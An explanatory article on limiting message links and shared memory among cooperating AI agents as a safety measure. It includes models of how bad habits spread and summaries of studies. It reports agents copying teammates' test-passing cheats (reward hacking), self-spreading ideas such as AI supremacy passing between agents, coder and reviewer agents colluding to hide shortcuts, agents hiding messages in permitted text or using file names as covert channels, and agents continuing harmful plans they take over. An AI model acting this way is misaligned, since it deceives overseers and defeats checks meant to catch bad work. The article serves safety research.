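# Restricting communication and shared memory among cooperating AI agents

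## What can be restricted, and what is it meant to prevent?

Restricting communication and shared memory is a proposed safety measure for organizations that put many AI agents to work on the same job. The operator decides which agents may message each other, which files and records they share, and how much text may pass between them. This is meant to make it less likely that habits and aims nobody assigned will take hold across the whole group. Builders of multi-agent systems already make these choices, usually based on cost and performance, and the proposal is that they consider safety as well.

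### Agents, and how text gets from one to another

An agent here means a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. At each step, the model reads the text in view, called its context, and writes more. The software turns part of that output into an action, such as running a program or editing a file, and adds the result to the context. The context also holds the instructions, the task and anything received from other agents. Its size is limited, and a new session normally starts with an empty context.

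The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay the same while the agent works. So if one agent picks up a habit from another during a job, it must do so through the text in its context. Restriction is conceivable because software carries all of this text, and the people who run the software can make it block some of it. Limits inside one team can't prevent habits from spreading more slowly through training, since developers may train later models on text that earlier agents produced.

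Agents can communicate directly through messages, which the software delivers to a named recipient. They can also communicate less directly through files, which any agent with access can read later, including agents created after the file was written. A memory store is a collection of notes that the software searches, copying whatever looks relevant into an agent's context, so an agent can receive an entry without asking for it. Files, memory stores, code repositories and logs are all shared state, meaning anything that several agents can read and at least one can write.

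Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a team of 16 agents at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. The agents, all copies of the model Claude, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions to write, was 100,000 lines long and could build the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no orchestrator (an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results) and sent each other no messages, so all of their coordination went through shared state. Each session started with no context. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, did the work, merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file. Carlini also instructed the agents to keep progress notes for later sessions.

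### The shape of the network

The communication topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. It is easiest to draw as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between each pair that can exchange messages.

| Topology | Who can exchange messages | Links among *n* agents | Links among 16 | Most steps between two of the 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | One hub with every other agent | *n* − 1 | 15 | 2 |
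| Chain | Neighbours in a line | *n* − 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Ring | Neighbours in a circle | *n* | 16 | 8 |
| Mesh | Every agent with every other | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 120 | 1 |

The number of links in a mesh grows with the square of the number of agents, so 32 agents need 496 links in a mesh but only 31 in a star. Layouts with the same number of links can also route messages differently. A star and a chain of 16 agents each have 15 links, but in the star any message arrives within two steps, and almost all messages pass through one agent.

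Commercial products offer both sparse and dense arrangements. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes "subagents", which return their results to the agent that started them, and "agent teams", whose members message each other directly and share a task list. Subagents form a star and teams form a mesh, though not strictly, because named subagents can also message each other.

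There is some evidence that the shape affects what goes wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a strong association between topology and failure labels in 851 records of multi-agent runs (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). Layered pipelines, which resemble chains, tended to lose information between stages. Systems with a hub tended to fail at checking the work. Where agents posted to a common pool, later readers reinterpreted earlier entries and the work drifted from its specification. The records came from different software frameworks, whose other differences could have contributed to the association, so the team also built 408 runs inside a single framework and reported qualitatively the same associations. All of these were failures at tasks, so the results don't show whether shape has a similar effect on shared bad habits.

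A message graph also leaves out shared state. One file that all 16 agents can read and write connects all 120 pairs, regardless of the message links. The agents in Carlini's team had no links of the kind shown in the table, but every agent could still influence every other.

### The levers

Suppose the 16 agents start with no limits. Each can message any other, read and change everything, and send free-text messages of any length.

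An operator could start by restricting which agents can message each other. Splitting the 16 agents into four groups of four, with every agent linked to the others in its group, takes 24 links. Giving each group a lead and linking the four leads to each other adds 6, for a total of 30 instead of 120. A message from an agent working on the parser to one writing documentation may then need three steps and pass through two leads, either of which might shorten, garble or drop it.

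Memory needs finer settings, because reading and writing are separate permissions. Suppose a team of 16 agents keeps four stores: source code, task claims, progress notes and test logs. The operator then has 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 yes-or-no choices. The operator might let every agent read all the source code but change only its own directory, give each group its own progress notes, and delete the notes every week so that new sessions start without them. Giving each agent only the information it needs for its own part of the work is called compartmentalization, a term from human organizations that keep secrets.

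Finally, the operator can limit how much agents send each other and in what form. It can cap the number or length of messages, or replace prose with a form containing a task number, a file name and one of four status words. A field with four allowed values carries at most two bits, while a page of prose has room for an argument, a piece of code or an instruction to pass the page on. However, a form can hold more than it appears to. If agents name the files they create, they can write any text in the file-name field.

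None of this works piecemeal. Cutting the message links to 30 achieves little if all 16 agents still write to the same progress notes.

### The hypothesis

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across tasks. It is organization-wide if nobody assigned it and either most agents share it or the organization as a whole shows it. The restrictions are based on the hypothesis that a disposition needs a path to become organization-wide, so having fewer and narrower paths should make this harder.

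A toy calculation shows why the number of links might matter. Suppose one of the 16 agents has picked up a bad habit, and each link from an affected agent has one chance, with probability 0.2, of passing it on. In a ring, about 0.5 further agents catch the habit on average. In a star, the average is 0.76 if the habit starts at the edge and 3 if it starts at the hub. In a mesh, the first agent directly passes it to 3 others on average, each of those then exposes everyone still unaffected, and most of the team usually ends up with it. Narrower channels would lower the probability instead of the number of links, because a habit that takes a paragraph to explain may not be possible to convey through a form with four status words.

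Much depends on the assumption that an agent gets only one chance to pass a habit to another. Agents that exchange messages all day have many chances, and if none of them ever drops the habit, it will eventually reach every agent in any connected network, so having fewer links only delays the spread.

The calculation also covers only dispositions of individual agents, but an organization can show a disposition that none of its members has. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe hypothetical moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted posts. They would ascribe a goal to such a group only when this helps predict its behavior, as one might say a termite colony aims to build a mound. Here no bad disposition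 spreads from bot to bot, so it is much less clear what cutting links would achieve. In early 2025 they knew of no such example among advanced AI agents.

### Spread, convergence and joint action

People who favour restrictions have at least three different worries, and a limit that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Contagion is the spread of a behaviour from agents that show it to agents that see it. For example, one of the 16 agents might discover that the quick version of the test suite checks only a tenth of the files. It might then fix only those files and record the trick in the progress notes, where other agents could find it. The trick is an example of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. One-way exposure is enough for it to spread, because the other agents don't need to reply or even know who wrote the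 note.

Agents can converge on a convention without any of them misbehaving. They might settle on a naming style, or on treating a certain failing test as unreliable and skipping it. Many conventions are useful, and a team without any would be hard to work with. But a harmful convention looks much like a useful one to the agents following it, and no single agent introduced it.

Deliberate joint action alarms safety researchers most. For example, an agent that writes code and the agent that reviews it might agree not to report each other's shortcuts. Hammond and colleagues call such unwanted cooperation collusion. It matters because many plans for supervising AI use some AI systems to check others, and those plans fail if the systems cooperate with the ones they are checking. Collusion may also need very little communication. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can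 become correlated through a common cause, such as the same training, as well as through explicit communication.

On the face of it, then, removing links ought to do most against contagion and least against joint action between near-identical agents.

### Who has proposed limits, and why

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list seven factors that contribute to them. To improve security, they suggest restrictive communication protocols in safety-critical domains. These could support isolation, containment and caps on access to resources, so that one compromised agent does not bring down the rest. On collusion, they cite K. Eric Drexler's 2022 argument that it would be fairly easy to avoid by restricting agents' communication channels, training data and objectives. They add that very few people have investigated how robust safety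 schemes are to collusion.

They also ran a small experiment on what happens to information as it passes along a chain. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite the researchers tested whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The model is old and some of the prompts asked for things like a humorous tone, so a careful handoff between current agents should lose less. But the experiment shows that sending information along a long, narrow path can lose some of it.

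Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) link topology to risk more explicitly in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, a December 2025 taxonomy of risks that arise when language models interact with each other. They expect the danger to depend on the topology, how opaque the agents' reasoning is, and how far their objectives drift apart. They write that dense networks coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparse networks limit the spread but also hinder collective correction. This complicates the hypothesis, because removing a link that could spread a bad habit can also block warnings about it.

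The taxonomy sorts the worries above into three levels. "Prompt infection", in which one model treats an instruction buried in another's output as its own, belongs to exchanges among two to five agents. "False consensus" belongs to groups of dozens to hundreds, and collusion to whole systems. A team of 16 falls between the first two levels. Bisconti and colleagues trace false consensus to similarities in the agents' designs, prompts or training, which limits on messages would not change. They also propose measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents and the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. The scheme is conceptual, and they leave testing to later work.

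These proposals share the view that testing agents one at a time is not enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report supported by the Australian government, that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe collection. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that passes from agent to agent and misbehaviour that comes from an environment many agents share, such as a company's code repository, where one harmful feature could affect all of them at once. This distinction matters when choosing what to restrict, because limits on messages address only the agent-to-agent route.

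Restricting communication among agents may fail or do harm for several reasons. Copies of one model may behave alike without communicating. Agents that cannot share what they know may fail at the task even when they all have the same goal. If one hub relays every message, it can distort all of them. Agents may hide messages inside permitted text, as GPT-4 did undetected 26% of the time in a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe. They may also find channels that nobody intended. Anderson recounts that OpenAI's agents used file names as a message board during the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. Hammond and colleagues concede that in many settings restrictive protocols may be impractical or impossible to enforce.

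## Does misbehaviour spread along the connections between agents?

Removing links between agents should help most with the spread of bad behaviour, and several research groups tested this in 2026. They found that agents copy bad behaviour from agents they are linked to, often after seeing it once. Sparse networks can limit the spread, but some current models copy so readily that only an extremely sparse network would stop it.

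### When a habit spreads and when it dies out

Suppose each agent with a bad habit is visible to *k* other agents, each of which adopts the habit with probability *p*. The first adopter produces *kp* new adopters on average, those produce (*kp*)² more, and so on. Epidemiologists call *kp* the reproduction number. If it is above 1, the habit spreads until few unexposed agents remain. If it is below 1, the habit dies out after reaching an average of *kp*/(1 − *kp*) further agents. With *k* = 4, *p* = 0.2 gives a reproduction number of 0.8 and an average of 4 further adopters, while *p* = 0.3 gives 1.2 and continued growth.

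In real teams some agents have more links than others, and agents exchange many messages and sometimes drop a habit. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a threshold for this case. In each round, an adopter passes the habit along each of its links with probability β and drops it with probability δ. While adopters are rare, the list **s** of the agents' chances of having the habit changes as follows:

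**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*)

Here *A* is the link matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 everywhere else, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves **s** unchanged. The habit grows at first if βλ > δ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*.

The largest eigenvalue is the long-run factor by which exposures multiply each time a habit passes along the links. In a ring, each agent exposes 2 others, so the factor is 2. In a mesh of 16 agents, each exposes 15 others, so it is 15. In a star of 16, the hub exposes 15 agents, but each of those exposes only the hub. Exposures therefore multiply by 15 every two steps, which is an average factor of √15, or about 3.9, per step.

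| Layout of 16 agents | Links | Largest eigenvalue | Adoption chance per link and round above which the habit grows, if δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh | 120 | 15 | 3.3% |
| Four groups of four, with linked leads | 30 | 4.3 | 11.6% |
| Star | 15 | 3.9 | 12.9% |
| Ring | 16 | 2 | 25% |

Splitting the mesh into four groups removes three quarters of the links and makes the threshold about 3.5 times as high. The star has one fewer link than the ring, but its threshold is only about half as high because of the hub.

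All of these thresholds assume that agents sometimes drop the habit. If they never do (δ = 0), there is no threshold, and having fewer links only delays the spread. Real teams may be close to this case. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in teams of agents, fitted their equation to the results, and estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025. The claim eventually reached all the agents in a star, 98% in a mesh and 92% in a layered team resembling a chain.

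The equation also assumes that each exposure acts separately, but some behaviours catch on only after several examples. Damon Centola and Michael Macy studied such behaviours among people in a 2007 article, *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, which *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites. These behaviours can spread more easily in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other. Suppose an agent adopts a habit only after seeing two others with it. In the layout of four groups, if two agents in one group have the habit, both of their remaining teammates see two examples, so the whole group adopts it. If the same agents had random links, two adopters would rarely share a neighbour, and the habit would usually stop there. Grouping still protects the other groups, because each of their leads sees only one example,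 but this protection fails if the habit arises separately in two groups.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The largest experiments on copying concern reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a visible test file with one wrong expected value, so every correct solution failed a test. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or treat test inputs as special cases, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either submitted a correct solution that failed the test or stopped and pointed out the error. Cheating meant making that test pass, for instance with code that returned the wrong value.

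Agents in teams could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, each submission had a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The system accepted anything that passed the visible tests, including cheats.

Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. Changing the label to "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents still copied the cheat. When an AI reviewer had read and rejected the code, 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance also reduced copying. The cheat remained visible in all of these conditions, and Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

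Few layouts are safe at these rates. At 94%, the reproduction number stays below 1 only if at most one other agent sees each cheat, and at 34% only if at most two do.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record both times. Vaid also set up a handover in which a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, so any influence had to pass through the notes rather than a shared conversation. Similar handovers happen when a team divides long work into sessions.

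To study larger networks, Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, about 2,300 agents in all. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is good evidence that cheating spreads along links, although some agents cheated before any neighbour had. The evidence on which layout is safer is much weaker. In the clustered networks, agents sat on a grid with six neighbours each, and adjacent agents shared neighbours. The cheating rate was 26% there and 34% in networks with random links. One would expect a difference in this direction if a single example is enough to make an agent cheat, because more of the links in a clustered network lead to agents that have already seen the cheat. But there were too few networks to reliably detect a difference of this size, so it could be due to chance.

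Warnings from honest agents in the team chat reduced cheating when the record carried no labels, but largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. This supports Bisconti and colleagues' concern that removing links can block corrections, though only for corrections that arrive early.

The design probably raised the rates in two ways. Honest code could never pass, so cheats never competed with accepted honest work. Also, 16,129 of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, though the key conditions were repeated on other models.

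*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used problems that have honest solutions. The researchers trained small open-weight models in an environment with exploitable tests until the models learned to cheat. They then took code from these models that had passed the tests and showed it to agents running on 14 other models, which were working on different problems. After ten examples from the more infectious source, the share of submissions that cheated was 85% for Claude Opus 4.7, 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 5 and under 1% for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could revise its code, it cheated 25% of the time. Because susceptibility varies so much between models, a reproduction number measured on one can't be carried over to another.

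In the same experiment, repeated examples seemed to reinforce each other in one model but not in another. Qwen3-235B cheated 9% of the time after three examples and 41% after ten. If each example had acted independently, the rate after ten would have been about 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 52% to 85%, below the roughly 91% expected if the examples had acted independently. Whether clustering helps a cheat spread could therefore depend on the model, although all the examples here came from one teammate rather than several.

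Hu and colleagues also followed cheats along transmission chains, in which each agent saw *k* passing submissions from the agent before it. They show that a small share of cheats grows if *k*θ/*u* exceeds 1, where θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of the *k* examples is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it solves the problem when none is. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, for example, the ratio is 0.63 for agents that solve 80% of the problems, so cheats die out, but 1.67 for agents that solve only 30%, so cheats multiply. A team is therefore most at risk on hard problems, where honest examples are scarce. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of problems. But on problems that the model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, made up of Gemini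 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

A cheat spreads because it is useful to the agent that copies it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead whoever adopts them to pass them on. They evolved these ideas artificially. A language model rewrote candidate texts over several generations, and the researchers kept those that spread best. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI systems should dominate humans.

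In the first setting, six agents formed a coding team. One started with the idea in its instructions and could only send direct messages. The other five worked on a shared project and kept private memory files. An agent counted as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. When the first agent could message everyone, the belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely.

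In a second layout, the first agent could message only one teammate, which could message the rest. Adoption was low because the idea usually failed at the second hop. This is the clearest case in which removing links stopped a spread. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected these ideas for their success in the fully connected layout, where one hop was enough. The first agent also couldn't write files, so it couldn't use the shared project folder to get around the missing links.

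The second setting was a chain of meetings. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The software then wiped the context, so the idea survived only if the new agent had written it into its own files. Agents that had done so then met the next clean agents, for up to ten hops.

Many ideas from the coding team kept spreading here, but their content became diluted as each agent restated the message in its own words and merged it with its existing instructions. A call for AI rights turned into a general practice of treating the next agent as real, and a claim about American technological dominance turned into a note that the agents depended on Linux. The infection rate didn't fall as the content was diluted, so often only a harmless habit of passing something on survived. After the researchers evolved new ideas on two-hop chains, some of the new ideas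 stayed mostly intact over many hops, in part because they included instructions to copy the text word for word. Long paths can therefore dilute a harmful idea, but selection can produce ideas that resist dilution.

The chain also gives a version of the contagion threshold. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/*p* others. For ideas that made agents carry out an action such as installing software, this probability depended on where the previous agent had stored the text. It was 55% when the text was in a file added to the agent's instructions at every start, and 17% when it was in an ordinary file. By the 1/*p* rule, two meetings per agent are enough for spread in the first case, and about six are needed in the second.

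Adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned of self-spreading ideas reduced infection to almost nothing. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new texts against it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Agents with tasks to do were also less likely to pass ideas on, mostly because they got distracted. On a mock social network for agents, the researchers failed to evolve an idea that spread well by text alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real network of this kind. They describe the risk as real but currently limited.

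Susceptibility to one kind of contagion did not reliably predict susceptibility to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted the self-spreading ideas, often comparing them to computer worms when it refused them, but it was among the models that copied cheats most often in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. A cheat in a teammate's code contains no request to pass anything on, which may be why the model didn't treat it as an attack.

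### Reproduction numbers and the sending budget

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) directly estimates how the reproduction number depends on topology, using false claims instead of cheats. Six agents running on three models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of exchange. When an attacker introduced false claims or corrupted the checker, the reproduction number was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 when every agent was connected to every other, and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the links. The average cascade sizes were 2.1, 4.8 and 5.6, respectively. Without an attack, the reproduction number was at most 0.34 and false claims died out.

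Taken at face value, the estimates show that the ring kept false claims below the threshold and the denser layouts did not. But the formula for adoption behind these estimates already includes an agent's place in the network, so topology's effect is partly built in. Six agents are also too few for a scale-free network to differ much from a network with one or two hubs. If all links were equally infectious, the fully connected network should have had the highest estimate.

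The adoption rate per link probably differed between networks. Dividing Jamshidi's figures by the number of neighbours gives a rate of about 0.43 per link in the ring and 0.23 in the fully connected network. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a fitted rate per link and round of 0.92 in the layered team, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. Each message may influence an agent less when the agent receives many. If so, adding links increases contagion less than the eigenvalue alone suggests, and removing them reduces it less.

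Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, varied the number of links between agents while holding the rate per link fixed. Six agents running on Grok 4.3 had private reports with stated reliabilities from 74% to 90%, and one agent sent out a false claim with a stated reliability of 80%. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five, which is one third of the exposed agents in every layout. This result follows almost directly from the setup, because the model always chose the report with the higher stated reliability. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposures, but not that agents believe each other this readily in ordinary work. On the 12 tasks followed to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents in the ring, where each agent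 had two neighbours, and 33% in both denser layouts, so going from four neighbours to five made no difference.

Niu and colleagues also worked out when a network can be both accurate and resistant to false claims. Suppose that 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and that each takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. Each agent then needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. With their illustrative transmission rates, a false claim starts to multiply once agents have more than 25 neighbours, so a network with 16 to 25 neighbours per agent meets both requirements. If agents adopt claims twice as readily, no layout meets both. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, so extra neighbours may improve accuracy less than it suggests.

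So far, each link has carried the same traffic no matter how many links an agent has. Agents might instead have a fixed sending budget that they split among their neighbours. If each of 16 agents sends 30 messages, an agent in a mesh sends 2 to each of 15 others, and an agent in a ring sends 15 to each of 2. If each message has a 5% chance of passing on a habit, an average of 1.5 messages per agent will do so in either network. Niu and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed budget and equally susceptible agents, the threshold for early growth doesn't depend on topology.

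Topology still affects how far the habit spreads. In the ring, the 1.5 successful messages convert only about 1.07 different agents, because some go to an agent that has already adopted the habit. In the mesh they convert about 1.46. Layout also mattered in the researchers' simulations of 32 agents, where the chance of a sizeable outbreak ranged from 16% to 28% across layouts at one level of susceptibility. But an operator who removes links and lets agents send as much as before should expect a benefit smaller than the reduction in links. With shared files, writing a note once exposes every agent that reads it, so *k* is the number of readers, and a cap on messages has no effect on it.

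### What sparser links did and did not stop

Fewer links stopped some ideas at the second hop and reduced the number of agents that met a false claim early on, but they do not prevent habits that arise in many agents at once. When Vaid told agents that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. At that rate, a team of 16 would start with about five cheaters. If the team were split into four separate groups of four, about three of the groups would already have a cheater.

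Links between agents matter more when a behaviour rarely starts but spreads easily. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this combination at the technology company Tencent. Across four model set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they took over work with a harmful plan already under way, the rate was 40–95%. The researchers wrote the harmful plans into the agents' context and did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak. Still, if deployed agents behave like this, isolating them would prevent most of the harm, because few would start it on their own.

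Which links are removed may matter as much as how many. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents settling on a shared word. Overturning the convention took one sixth as many committed agents when they were placed at the hubs instead of at random. Agents can also differ widely in how much they transmit, which an average doesn't show. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of personal assistants whose users exchange documents, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

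Making agents less likely to copy what they see is an alternative to removing links, and is sometimes much more effective. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested stopped almost all spread without removing any links. General prohibitions are less reliable. All of Vaid's agents had instructions not to bypass the tests, yet 94% copied an accepted cheat. Neither a warning nor a sparser network would necessarily stop a preference from passing between similar models through ordinary-looking text, because the receiving agent has no visible example to reject.

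## Do connected agents settle on shared conventions and ideas?

A group of agents can become uniform without contagion, which requires an agent that already has the habit. In experiments, agents trying to match each other have settled on a convention that none of them favoured beforehand, and text passed through many agents has drifted toward what the model tends to write anyway. Removing links between agents tends to leave several local conventions rather than none, and text can drift over a long chain of handoffs even if nobody is trying to change it.

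### How a convention forms

The standard experiment on conventions is the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, using ten letters as names. At each step, the software picked two agents at random. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it earned, and then picked a letter. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. The instructions didn't mention a group, so agents had a reason to match their next partner but not to seek wider agreement.

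Groups still settled on a single letter. Several letters were about equally common at first, but then one pulled ahead and soon every agent used it. This took about 15 rounds across the whole group for three of the four models, and longer for the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus.

The letters were interchangeable, yet groups settled on some much more often than others. This came partly from preferences the agents already had. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because most agents picked it before they had any record of earlier interactions. But groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. With only Q and M available, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, which is consistent with an even split. In their third, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

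The skew came from how the model reacted to particular histories. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match either time, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, picked Q next only 45% of the time. A developer who tests one agent with an empty record will not see this difference.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. A group may therefore return to a bad convention after an operator corrects it once. Every agent in these experiments could meet every other, so the results don't show what happens when some pairs of agents can't interact.

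### Chance, bias and group size

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) ran naming games without any reward, and groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still converged on a shared name. Tanaka attributes this to agents having to say one name even when they are undecided between two. The listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to use the same name, which the next listener also treats as evidence. If agents could send each other their exact probabilities, a group that started out neutral would stay neutral.

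Narrow messages can make agents agree sooner on an arbitrary choice. In Tanaka's model, sending *m* independent picks per message instead of one weakens the random push toward agreement by a factor of *m*. Experiments with GPT-4o followed this pattern. A form with four status words resembles the *m* = 1 case because it hides how unsure the sender was. Such a form may keep out a paragraph that teaches a bad habit but still speed up arbitrary agreement on one of the four words.

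Larger groups agree more slowly in this model, and chance has less influence on the result. Suppose agents lean slightly toward one of two options. The probability that the group settles on that option is approximately

*P* ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−*mNh*/α))

Here *N* is the number of agents, *h* is the strength of the lean, and α is how far a listener moves toward each message it receives. With *m* = 1, α = 0.2 and *h* = 0.02, an otherwise undecided agent names the favoured option 50.5% of the time, and a group of 16 settles on that option about 83% of the time. If the operator splits the team into four isolated groups of four, each group settles on it only about 60% of the time, and all four groups end up with the same option only about 15% of the time. The split therefore usually produces at least two conventions, although each group is still more likely than not to settle on the favoured option.

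Real models can depart further from their individual preferences than this formula suggests. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five interactions. They then used these probabilities to simulate very large groups. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 agreed on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 agreed on it 72% of the time, groups of 100 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always.

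Groups can also settle on the option their members individually disfavor. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet for two of the models groups settled on "her", and for the other two they settled on "his". In nearly all cases the outcome became certain once the group was large enough, which took anywhere from 2 to about 10,000 agents.

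Flint and colleagues call these departures collective misalignment, meaning that the group differs from its members, not that it has harmful aims. The convention that four agents adopt in an operator's test may not be the one that 16 or 1,000 agents adopt. Splitting a team changes the group size, so it could change which convention each part adopts as well as how many conventions there are.

### Sixteen agents with three links each

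Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, which had ten letters to choose from. Each agent was linked to exactly three others, so every network had 24 links. In the four networks they call decentralized, paths between agents were short and an agent's neighbours were rarely linked to each other. The four they call centralized mostly had tight clusters with longer paths between them. None was a star, with one agent linked to all the others.

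They also varied how many past interactions an agent could see, and completed 432 runs. One linked pair played in each round, and each run lasted 1,600 rounds, or about 200 interactions per agent. They counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rose noticeably above its final level.

| Interactions remembered | Rounds to settle, decentralized | Rounds to settle, centralized | Final matches, decentralized | Final matches, centralized |
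| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in the decentralized networks and made it almost five times as fast in the centralized ones. But the centralized networks often settled on several local conventions rather than a single shared one. An agent in a cluster meets the same few partners repeatedly, and a long record of successful matches with them gives it little reason to change. If its record is short, one or two mismatches with an outsider may be enough to change its choice. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use at the end.

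In all eight layouts, agents that bridged different parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did. In the team of four groups with linked leads, the leads would be the bridging agents, dealing with both their own group's convention and those of the other leads.

The study shows that the arrangement of links between agents and the agents' memory can determine whether a group ends up with one convention or several. It doesn't show what removing links does, because all eight layouts had the same number of links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert checked 240 sampled decisions with two other models, which made the same choice about 95% of the time, but they didn't repeat the full runs with those models.

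Splitting agents into isolated groups that settle on their own conventions is safer if the worst outcome is a harmful convention across the whole organization, but riskier if one affected group is enough to do serious damage. Suppose any group has a 10% chance of settling on a harmful convention, regardless of its size. A single team of 16 has a 10% chance that all its agents adopt one. Splitting the team into four isolated groups raises the chance that at least one group does so to 34%, but lowers the chance that all four do to 0.01%. The expected number of affected agents is 1.6 either way. This calculation assumes that the groups settle independently, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model.

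### One word before acting

Agreeing on a letter is harmless, but agents can also use a few words to agree on an action. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this with a game called the Stag Hunt. Four agents, each running on a different model, choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3, and one that hunts the stag gets nothing unless the other three do too. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others hunt it is above 30%. If the others decide independently, this requires a chance of about 67% for each.

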